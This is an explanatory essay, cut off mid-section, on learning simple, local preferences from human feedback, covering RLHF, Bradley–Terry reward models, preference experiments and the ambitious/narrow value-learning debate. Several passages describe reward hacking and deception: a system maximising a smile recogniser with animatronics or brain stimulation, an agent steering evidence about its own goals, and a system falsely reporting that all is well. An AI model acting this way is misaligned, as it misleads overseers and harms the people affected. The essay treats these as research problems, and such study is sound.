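# Learning simple, local preferences from human feedback as a special case of value learning

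## Value learning, ambitious and narrow

Value learning is the problem of getting an AI system to learn what people want and act on it. The system may learn from a person's behaviour, a demonstration, an answer to a question or a choice between two options. Researchers use the term for projects of very different scope. Some ask how a machine far more capable than any person could learn enough about human values for people to trust it with the long-term future. Others train a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short video clips for an hour and asking which clip looks more like a backflip.

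In the backflip case, the system learns a preference that is both simple and local. A preference is simple if it concerns a single quality that a person can judge quickly and fairly consistently. It is local if a person can judge that quality from the item at hand, without forecasting distant consequences. A preference for cheerful paragraphs is both simple and local, whereas a preference for wise pension reforms is neither.

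Suppose a program writes messages for birthday cards, and its owner wants them to be warm. The program's *policy* is the rule by which it turns a request (such as a card for an aunt who is turning eighty and keeps bees) into a message. To improve the policy by reinforcement learning, the owner needs a *reward*, a number that measures how good each message is. Training then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring messages become more likely. Nobody has a formula for warmth, and rewarding messages for each use of the word "love" would soon produce cards that contain little but that word. So the owner gives *human feedback* instead. She reads two drafts and picks the warmer one, which yields one *comparison*. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many comparisons to predict her choices, and it can then score drafts she has never read. Those scores serve as the reward for training the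 policy.

Developers use the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on large language models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides RLHF into the same two parts, fitting a reward model to people's rankings and fine-tuning the language model to make preferred answers more probable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a replacement for hand-written reward functions.

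### Why learn values at all

It is hard to specify what we want even from ordinary machines. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human–robot interaction at Stanford, said in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) that most people, asked what they want from a self-driving car, would answer "collision avoidance". A car that pursues only safety drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick, and longer lists of goals still leave things out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the simpler examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying people's preferences.

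In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) explained why such gaps get worse as systems get more capable. His main example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise positive human emotion from faces, voices and body language, then have a more intelligent system produce as much of that emotion as possible. Soares replied that the best-scoring plan would be to manufacture enormous numbers of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser.

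The argument behind this roughly treats every achievable outcome as a point in a space with three axes: how many human-shaped objects seem happy, how large they are on average, and how much they matter morally. Human experience fills one small region of that space, where practically everything that smiles like a person is a full-sized person. Hibbard's goal covers only the number of objects, and that number is highest when the objects are tiny and have no moral worth, so a system that maximises it will produce those. Forbidding animatronics does not help much, because the system will still maximise the number by the nearest remaining method, such as directly stimulating the pleasure centres in human brains.

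Hibbard's recogniser was learned, and the criterion it learned was close to a simple, local one. So the example counts against both hand-written goals and giving a powerful optimiser a single learned quality as its goal.

Soares still thought learning was the more promising approach, by analogy with vision. Nobody can write down a formal criterion for a cat in a video stream, yet engineers can build a system that learns to recognise cats from labelled examples. Similarly, a value learner would use labelled data to adjust how it rates the outcomes its actions might bring about. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, reaches the same conclusion from philosophy. Philosophers cannot agree on how to express "happiness" in other abstract terms, let alone in code, and when a task is too complex to program, the usual remedy is to have the machine learn it.

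A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, reasonably objected that specifying values through data is still specifying them. Somebody has to decide what counts as "the human", what to do when that human is inconsistent, and how to choose among the many goals that would explain the same actions, and any of these decisions could be wrong. Shah agreed with most of this and argued that learning human values in full is probably the wrong target. The objection is much weaker for the birthday-card program, because its owner says which draft is warmer and nobody has to infer her goals from how she lives.

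Daniel Dewey had given the problem a formal shape in 2011. His agent begins with many candidate utility functions (rules that score outcomes) and is unsure which is the right one. In Petersen's notation, the agent's estimate of the value of a possible world $w$ is

$$\hat{U}(w) = \sum_i U_i(w)\, P(\nu(U_i) \mid w)$$

where $U_i$ is a candidate, $\nu(U_i)$ is the proposition that this candidate is correct, and the probability depends on the evidence that world contains. The forum post *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that can bring someone a sandwich either at work or at home. Put some invented numbers on it. The drone's evidence gives 70% to "sandwich at work is worth 1, at home 0" and 30% to the reverse. Flying straight to the office has an expected value of 0.7. Suppose the drone can first wait for a text message that settles the matter. In the futures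 where the message reads "home", nearly all the weight sits on the home function, and a delivery there is worth about 1. Waiting is then worth almost 1 in total, less the cost of a late lunch. So the agent has a reason to find out what its owner wants.

It can also have a bad reason to influence the answer, because futures that contain evidence for an easily satisfied utility function look attractive too. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, since the goal changes to fit the facts. Somebody also still has to supply $\nu$, the standard of correctness, so the commenter's complaint still applies.

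Value learning, as defined, also requires the system to act on what it has learned, and a system can understand what people value without acting on it. Soares compares a machine that understands its designers to humans, who can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without concluding that contraception is abhorrent. The forum post *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which was impossible ten years ago. This seems broadly right for current language models, but it only addresses whether they understand. In the birthday-card program, acting on the learned preferences takes a separate step, in which the training procedure pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

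### Christiano's two extremes

Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip paper, introduced the field's usual pair of terms in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* on Arbital. He noticed that people interpret the idea of building a system that "learns what I want" in two ways.

In ambitious value learning, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. If the person died tomorrow, it could carry on pursuing their goals. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the sort of civilisation people would have wanted. Over months or years, it might pursue subgoals quite unlike the ones its user would have chosen, because the system's subgoals serve the user's real aims better.

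In narrow value learning, the system learns the subgoals and instrumental values the user is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without introducing new ones. It may correct mistakes that the user would recognise as mistakes, but it does not take a very different course of action for the user's ultimate good.

Christiano considered the ambitious project very hard, for reasons that more computing power would not obviously remove. It has to answer questions on which people are unsure and contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doubted that a unified "what I want" exists in many such cases. It also has to extrapolate to questions few people have faced, such as which kinds of creatures to care about. In the narrow project, a system only has to do at least as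 well as a human where preferences are inconsistent or underdetermined. That standard may not stay high enough, since a sufficiently clever machine could make plans far better than human ones, and people will want to use them. Christiano nonetheless argued that the narrow approach can do more than it first appears to.

Philosophers have long distinguished *instrumental* values, which matter for the sake of something else, from *final* values, which matter for their own sake. Petersen's example is AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself. It came to value its queen above its knights, but only because queens help to win games, and it would sacrifice the queen whenever that led to a win. Christiano's narrow learner, by contrast, has learned that the Tuesday appointment matters but may not know what it is for, like a chess player who knows that queens are valuable but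 has never heard of checkmate. Such a learner cannot work out for itself when the subgoal has stopped making sense, so a person has to stay around to tell it.

### Shah's definition, and whether it is the same one

Shah used "ambitious" and "narrow" with a different emphasis in 2018 and 2019. He used ambitious value learning to mean learning an explicit utility function that captures "what humans care about", so that a system that maximises it can do better for people than they could do for themselves. He treated this purely as a way of *defining* good behaviour. To isolate that question, he allowed absurd resources, including unlimited data from humans in simulated environments with fake memories. This sets aside several practical problems, such as a system acting on its utility function before it has finished learning it.

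*What is narrow value learning?* defines narrow value learning as producing "behavior that we want in some narrow domain", with no expectation that it will carry over to novel circumstances. The simplest form is imitation, where the system copies its supervisor and so can hardly surpass her. Learning from preferences over behaviour can go further, because a person can often recognise a good performance that she could not give, such as a backflip in the body of a one-legged simulated robot. Shah ranks narrow learners by the generality of their domain. A system that learns which foods a person likes is very specific, while one that learns their life goals and helps achieve them is very general. If the domain is extended to all possible inputs, the result looks much like ambitious value learning.

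A reader soon noticed that the two definitions differ on behavioural cloning, which trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's actions directly. Shah's definition includes it because it produces wanted behaviour in a domain, while Christiano's arguably excludes it because a pure copier need not learn anyone's subgoals. Shah agreed that his own definition includes it but was unsure whether Christiano's excludes it, since he thought a sufficiently good copier would have to pick up instrumental goals and values to work well. He had deliberately reused the term, intending his definition as another way to describe the same thing.

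The gap still exists, at least for models of limited capacity, because modelling the purpose behind an action can change what the system does. Another commenter gave the example of a person who does X half the time and Y half the time, and a learner that can predict the details of X but not of Y. The cloner does X half the time and makes a crazy, failed attempt at Y the other half. A system that uses inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour. It assigns X a decent reward and sticks to X.

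The difference between Christiano's and Shah's definitions matters little for a criterion like warmth. The reward model represents something the owner wants, as Christiano's definition requires, and the result is wanted behaviour in a limited domain, as Shah's requires. It seems sensible to let "narrow value learning" cover both senses.

### The easiest corner

The term "narrow" comes from the literature. "Simple" and "local" are additional restrictions that limit the topic to the easiest cases of narrow value learning. Christiano's appointment example is not one of these cases, because avoiding inconvenience to anyone involves several people's interests at once, and the inconvenience may not show until later.

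A simple, local criterion is narrower than human values in general in three ways: the system has to handle fewer situations, a person judges fewer qualities, and that person doesn't have to look as far ahead. Two of the cases below, the cheerful text and the summaries, come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on people's choices among four candidate texts.

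| What the system learns | Range of situations | Qualities judged | How far the judge looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful text | Short continuations of book excerpts | One, plus a rule against offensive content | Not beyond the passage |
| A backflip | One simulated robot | One | A second or two of video |
| A good summary | News articles and Reddit posts | Several, traded off against each other | Not beyond the article and its summary |
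| A good life | Anything that may happen to a person | Many, some of them hard to compare | Decades |

The summary row shows that a task can be local without being simple. Judging a summary is as local as judging the cheerful passage, since everything the judge needs is on the page. But Ziegler and colleagues call the evaluation of summaries "both subjective and multidimensional". A labeller may have a clear view of whether a summary is accurate, grammatical, free of repetition or complete, and still have to choose among four summaries that each fail in a different way.

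A preference about a single quality can still be hard to judge on the spot, or apply in many situations. Whether a chess move wins is a single quality in a tiny domain, but a judge may need to look thirty moves ahead to see it. Politeness is visible on the spot but comes up in nearly every situation. This breadth is itself a difficulty for general-purpose models. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can enumerate all the uses and outputs of such a model to reach a fully aligned end state.

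The look-ahead column concerns the *judge*. The robot has to crouch, launch and rotate in the right order over many time steps, but the person comparing clips only has to watch. Locality can also fail for reasons other than distance in time. Soares describes an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on the operator, and in both cases report that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second course. The operator doesn't have to predict anything here, but can't see that the friend was abandoned.

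The good life is at the far end of all three scales, and some research addresses it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning both AI systems and institutions with what people value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) warns that human preferences may be incomplete when a person acts, because some values are incommensurable and much depends on context. A person asked to choose between two lives may therefore have no ranking for a system to learn.

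*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates *value grounding*, what a value means in a particular domain, from a person's *value system*, how they rank values against one another. Its method learns groundings from comparisons between courses of action, much as the birthday-card program learns warmth. A single criterion needs only a grounding, because there are no other values to rank it against.

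Another dispute is whether learning a preference amounts to learning a *value*. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that alignment work tends to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, and that philosophers increasingly doubt that they are. This doubt matters little for the birthday cards, because the owner only wanted the program to learn her preference for the warmer draft. It matters far more when a system is meant to learn what makes a good life, because people routinely prefer things that they would not, on reflection, say they value.

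## Turning human judgements into a score

The owner of the birthday-card program makes choices, but training needs numbers. To get from one to the other, developers have to assume something about how people choose. The usual assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden score, and the chance that a person prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For cards A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$,

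$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the person picks A. With equal scores the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, a gap of 2 makes it 88% and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other.

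Fitting a reward model runs the formula backwards: the choices are known, and the scores have to make them probable. The probability of the whole set of choices is the product of the individual probabilities, and this product is the *likelihood* of the scores. Developers usually minimise its negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

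In each comparison, $w$ is the item the person picked and $l$ is the one she rejected. Suppose the model scores card A 2 points above card B. If she picks A, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss, and if she picks B, it adds 2.13. A model that scored the cards equally would add 0.69 either way. Suppose she sees the same two cards on four different days and picks A three times. The gap that makes these choices most likely is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, because the formula then gives A a 75% chance of being picked. If she picks A all four times, no finite gap is best, since a larger one always fits slightly better. Developers therefore add a penalty that discourages extreme values.

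In practice, the reward model is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a number, and training adjusts its weights until the loss falls. The same weights score every card, so if people keep preferring cards that mention the aunt's bees, a new card that mentions them will score higher too. Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model on top of the language model they wanted to train, adding a randomly initialised layer that converts its final internal representation into a score. The reward model therefore didn't have to learn English from the labels.

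Human judges can't always choose between two items, and they sometimes make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, which counted as half a win for each item, or say that they couldn't compare the two, in which case the pair was dropped. They also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, a large enough gap between two scores makes a wrong answer practically impossible, so a single accidental answer can distort the scores badly. With the random answers included, the predicted chance of a preference never rises above 95%.

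Where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained agents on comparisons with a quarter of the labels flipped. Training collapsed when the flips were random, but was barely affected when they were concentrated on near-ties or came from a bias towards whichever item appeared first. This bias cancels out on average if the order of presentation is unrelated to quality.

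The model extends easily to a choice among several items. The chance of picking item $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

If four items score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the best one wins about 48% of the time and each of the others about 17%. The best item would still win 73% of the time against any one of the others, but here it has to beat all three at once. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four texts because they have to read the prompt anyway, and showing four texts instead of two spreads that effort over more texts. The drawback is that the labeller's choice doesn't show how the three rejected texts rank against each other.

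### What the choices leave open

If we add 5 to every score, the extra factor of $e^5$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the data fix only the differences between scores. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the rewards to an average of zero. For text, the owner compares only drafts written for the same request, never a birthday card with a condolence note, so her choices don't fix the differences between scores for different requests. Adding 5 to the score of every birthday card and nothing to the condolence notes would fit her choices equally well. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a card that scores higher than the other drafts may still be cold if the others were colder.

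A more general version of the formula multiplies every score by a number $\beta$ for how reliably the person picks the better item. Doubling the scores and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged, so the size of a gap between scores measures how consistently someone chooses, not how much she cares. An owner who always spots a missing comma, and always minds it slightly, will produce a larger gap for commas than for a question of tone that she cares about deeply but judges inconsistently.

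Yu gives a case where this loss of information leads to the wrong decision. One action always pays 0. Another pays 1 nine times in ten and costs 20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. A judge who compares outcomes will prefer the gamble's result 90% of the time, so a system that learns from win rates alone learns to gamble. Yu's own method uses win rates directly, without a reward model. But a reward model fitted to a judge who never errs has much the same trouble, because an outcome of −20 loses to 0 exactly as often as an outcome of −2 does. This matters little for warmth, where no single card is a catastrophe. (The Bradley–Terry assumption can also fail outright, for instance when someone's preferences run in a circle.)

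### Nine hundred comparisons for a backflip

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that this could work with deep neural networks and a tolerable amount of human effort. A person compared two clips of an agent's behaviour and said only which was better, without identifying the moments that made it better. Because the agents acted over time, the reward model scored each moment from what the agent observed and did. A clip's score was the sum over its moments, and the Bradley–Terry formula compared the two sums.

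Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acted in its environment and learned, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to increase the predicted reward.
2. The system cut pairs of clips from that behaviour and showed them to a person.
3. The reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far, or on Atari games to the latest 3,000.

The clips lasted one to two seconds. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. With longer ones, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers chose roughly the shortest length in that range. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer. They worked from a one- or two-sentence description of the task and an instruction to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, better meant that its centre moved to the right, and height broke ties.

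The contractors were thus applying a criterion that somebody had already put into words. This part of the work tested whether an agent could learn a known goal from comparisons. It used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to score the results. On the robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as those from a simulated judge that never erred. On the Ant task, which used a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than the simulated judge's, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

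Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons. In Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their feedback beat one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the actual game score. Most of these tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time, according to the paper. Five thousand labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

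The backflip task had no reward function. A person answered 900 queries in under an hour, roughly one every four seconds, and the Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. With 800 queries, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro driver learned to stay level with the other cars. The researchers judged success on these tasks by watching the results. They also gave the feedback themselves, so the backflip shows only that an hour was enough for people who knew the system well. The evidence about contractors comes from the benchmark tasks, where each result with human feedback rests on a single run.

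An hour of judging covers very little of what an agent does (less than 1% of its interactions in these experiments), so it seems important to ask about the right clips. Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked about those on which the three models disagreed most. For example, they would ask about a pair if the models gave the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, but probably not if all three gave it 60%. This is a form of *active learning*, in which the system selects the questions it is trained on.

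Choosing queries by disagreement worked less well than one might expect. When the team removed one component at a time, they found that in some tasks this method "actually impairs performance" compared with choosing queries at random. They had already called it a crude approximation. Ideally the system would estimate how much each answer would improve its later behaviour, and disagreement is only loosely related to that. Three models may disagree most about an odd fall that a competent robot would never repeat. The tests also used simulated judges, which can assess strange clips as easily as ordinary ones, so the method might do even worse with people.

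The timing of the comparisons mattered more. When they all came from the beginning of training, the policy's behaviour later changed to something nobody had judged, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that kept repeating the same sequence.

### Treating every signal as a choice

People reveal what they want in many ways besides picking between two clips. They push a robot's arm aside, switch the machine off, or show it how to do the job. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices. To interpret one, the robot needs a set of options $C$ that the person could have chosen from. It also needs a *grounding* $\psi$, which translates each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can score. The chance that the person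 chooses option $c$ is then

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

With two clips and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The person chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and comes closer to always choosing the best option as $\beta$ grows.

The off switch shows why the framework is useful. Nobody can score a button press directly, but pressing the switch stops the robot where it is, and leaving it alone lets the robot finish its planned path. A person who presses it has therefore made an ordinary comparison between those two outcomes.

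The robot can use such a choice to update its beliefs. Suppose it gives even odds to two possibilities: crossing the rug is 2 points worse for its owner, or it makes no difference. The owner compares two otherwise equal paths, one across the rug and one around it, and picks the one around. She would do so 88% of the time if the rug mattered and 50% of the time if it didn't. The probability that the rug matters therefore rises to 64%, and to 76% if she makes the same choice again. If she had instead switched the robot off at the edge of the rug, the robot would have done the same calculation with different paths.

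Jeon and colleagues work out the options and the grounding for many kinds of feedback, including these:

| What the person does | Options she is assumed to have had | Behaviour her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two clips | The two clips | The clip itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every possible way of acting | The demonstration itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
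| Switches the robot off | Off, or leave it running | Stopping here, or finishing the planned path |
| Praises or scolds | Praise, or scold | What the robot did, or what she had expected of it |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Every instruction she might have given | Any path that fits the words |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward function she might have written | What the robot does with that function in its training environment |

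The inference is most likely to go wrong in the middle column, the options the person could choose from. When someone compares two clips on a screen, the options are clear to everyone. In most of the other cases the robot has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. For example, the robot might assume that someone chose to leave it running as it crossed the rug, when that person was out of the room.

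### Demonstrations

Demonstrations require the strongest assumptions about the person, because she has to be able to do the task nearly as well as it can be done. But they can reveal a lot at once. In an example by Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two paths that both end at the goal. The robot learns that she dislikes having the rug walked on, and nothing about the goal. If she demonstrates a path instead, the robot learns that she wants it to avoid the rug, keep it clean and get to the goal, because she could have walked anywhere and chose to go there.

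*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists drawbacks of learning from demonstrations. It is difficult to surpass the demonstrator, good demonstrations aren't always available, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, someone who drives fast may well prefer a driverless car that doesn't. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes how errors compound when a system simply copies actions. A small mistake takes the system into a situation the demonstrator never met, where its next mistake is likely to be larger.

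Kaufmann and colleagues' remaining objection is that demonstrations don't fully determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if a demonstrator follows the exponential choice rule above at each step, exactly two ambiguities remain even when their behaviour is completely known. The first is *potential shaping*: adding a bonus for entering a promising position and subtracting it on leaving doesn't change the person's behaviour. The second is that reward can be moved among the possible results of an action, as long as the average stays the same. Neither affects what the robot should do in the same surroundings. But if the odds of those results change, say because the floor is now wet, two reward functions that used to lead to the same actions can lead to different ones.

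### Ratings

A comparison yields at most one bit of information, and it is purely relative. A person who sees two bad clips can call them equal but can't say that both are bad. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, collect ratings instead. A person watches one clip at a time and puts it in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good".

The new method uses only the order of the classes. It takes one clip from each class and ranks the clips by predicted reward. The loss is the mean squared difference between each clip's rank and its class. If the classes are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. An earlier rating method pulled every clip in a class towards the same score, which erases real differences between two "good" clips. The new method assumes only that every clip in a higher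 class is truly better than every clip in a lower one. The mathematical guarantees also require that the rater never makes a mistake.

In simulated tests on six robot tasks, the agent learned significantly faster than with any rival method on three tasks and finished with higher returns on four. Three of the rival methods learn from comparisons. Eight people also gave 100 ratings per task on one or two tasks each. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. They reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

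This seems to contradict Christiano and colleagues, who chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Yu found a similar advantage for comparisons when language models were the judges. Their comparisons were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their scores for single items, and the difference was larger for the stronger judge. The conflict is smaller than it looks because Kharyal and colleagues discard the numbers and keep only the order. They also trained a separate reward model for each participant, so it didn't matter if one person's 4 was another's 12. In their tests with human raters, they compared their method only with the earlier rating method. Their study doesn't settle whether ratings beat comparisons when many people label the same data.

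Comparisons can be unreliable when both clips are bad. Yu trained agents on a simulated landing task using only a language model's comparisons. The agents satisfied an extra requirement that the hand-written reward had left out, but they landed far less often than agents trained on perfect comparisons. Nearly every attempt early in training is a failure, and the language model did little better than chance at telling one failure from another.

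A problem specific to ratings is that people's standards drift. People tend to praise or scold a robot relative to what they expected of it, so a clumsy step that earns praise early in training may earn a scolding later, when they expect more. Kharyal and colleagues allow for this by starting with several classes of bad rating and merging them into one as the robot improves.

### Corrections

When someone grabs a robot's arm and redirects it, she may only be rescuing a bad situation, and from a better starting point she would have done something else. Treating the new path as the one she wanted therefore often reads too much into the correction.

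*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) makes the weaker assumption that the corrected path is better than what the robot was about to do. Each correction then gives a set of comparisons, in which each point on the new path is preferred to the corresponding point on the old one. A formula very close to Bradley–Terry converts these comparisons into a score.

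The timing of a correction also provides information. Wang assumes that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before she intervened, so she would prefer each moment to the one after it. The data were 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly useful for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Comparisons from before it were better for predicting how soon she would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds in the tuning runs, against 1.2 for the others. A version that combined both did well on each task, including with people whose corrections it had not been trained on.

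These tests measure prediction. Wang hasn't yet used the learned scores to control the robot, so we don't know whether doing so would mean it needs fewer corrections.

### A reward that someone wrote down

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a hand-written reward function is only evidence about what its author wanted, even though it looks like an instruction, and that the robot should interpret it in light of the situations she had in mind. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour *in the training environment*. If the owner of the card program awards a point for each use of "love", she has probably noticed that the warm cards on her desk use the word, but she hasn't thought about a card that contains nothing else.

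"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. In one version, the designer gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, but forgets about lava because the training maps have none. A robot that takes these rewards literally may drive straight through lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design accounts for the fact that lava's value made no difference in training, so the designer could have written the same rewards whether she thinks lava is worth −10, 0 or +1. It therefore stays uncertain about lava, plans for the worst plausible value, and goes around.

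In simulation, this robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no sensor reading that meant "lava". Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch of ground into the known types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The other robot's inference became harder because it had to reason from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels instead of the raw sensor readings. The cautious robot also can't tell an unfamiliar danger from an unfamiliar benefit, so it would steer around a pot of gold too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer.

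According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method requires knowledge of which reward the designer wrote, which others she could have written, and how a robot would behave under each. It also assumes she checked the behaviour in training with some care. If she copied the reward from another project, the robot will infer intentions from numbers she never thought about.

### Deciding what to ask for

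All these signals are evidence about the same reward function, so a robot can combine them. If they are independent given the reward, it multiplies their probabilities. It can also choose which kind of feedback to request by estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty about the reward, allowing for the time each takes.

Jeon and colleagues tried this in small simulated environments. It was best to ask for demonstrations early on, when the robot knew little, and for comparisons later, to refine a roughly correct estimate. Other researchers had already chosen the same order by hand. For the birthday cards, the owner would write a few warm cards herself before choosing between drafts.

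## Why some qualities are easier to learn than others

Suppose the owner of the birthday-card program sees the same two drafts on twenty different days and picks each ten times. A reward model trained on her choices will give the drafts equal scores. Those scores are correct if the drafts are equally warm, but not if one congratulates the aunt on a garden she had to give up last spring and the owner, reading quickly, never noticed. The owner would have rejected that draft every time if she had seen the mistake.

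Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a model of human choices that separates these two cases. It works with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of picking one item divided by the chance of picking the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are simply the difference between two scores, so log-odds of 2 again mean an 88% chance. Xing replaces that difference with

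$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \eta + \beta \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference, meaning the one the person would see after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier $\beta$ is her attention, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first draft or the longer one. Both can change from one comparison to the next, because some differences take more effort to see than others.

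The formula comes from *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which gathering information takes effort and people gather only as much as the decision seems worth. Attention is one divided by the effort that information takes. Xing derives the formula for a person facing one body of evidence, then assumes it holds for labels in general. The theorems therefore describe what would follow if people chose this way.

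In this model, a comparison can be hard because the items are close ($\Delta$ is small) or because the difference is hidden ($\beta$ is small). A difference of 0.1 seen with an attention of 1 gives log-odds of 0.1, and so does a difference of 5 seen with an attention of 0.02. In both cases the better item wins about 52% of the time, and a reward model treats both as near-ties. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help tell the two cases apart. Xing proves that any proposed scores can fit the choices perfectly, given some set of default tendencies. This is a particular worry for AI safety because a fluent but subtly misleading answer has the kind of fault that a hurried judge misses.

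### How uneven attention reverses a ranking

If attention is the same in every comparison and there are no default tendencies, low attention does not change the ranking. For example, an attention of one half turns true values of 2, 1 and 0 into scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.

Uneven attention is more dangerous. Xing gives an example with three items, which we can imagine as birthday cards. Card C is curt and has a true value of 0. Card B is openly affectionate and has a value of 1. Card A has a value of 2, but its warmth lies in an allusion to something the aunt said years ago, which the owner usually misses. She compares each pair equally often. With the overall scale set to one of the values Xing checked, the numbers are:

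| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | How often she picks the better card | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

In every pair, she picks the better card more than half the time. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B above A even though A is better.

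When every pair comes up equally often, the fitted scores rank the items by their total wins. Suppose each pair is compared 100 times. A beats B 60 times and C 60 times, which gives it 120 wins. B beats A 40 times and C 88 times, which gives it 128. B ranks above A because its advantage over C is so easy to see. More comparisons would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

The example also suggests a test. If a single set of scores explained her choices, the log-odds of A over C would equal those of A over B plus those of B over C, which is 2.4, but they are only 0.4. Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly only if the log-odds add up in this way around every loop of comparisons. Choices can pass this test and still produce the wrong scores. If the owner leans towards longer cards by a fixed amount per line, her log-odds will still add up,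 and the reward model will give longer cards higher scores for warmth.

### The price of low attention

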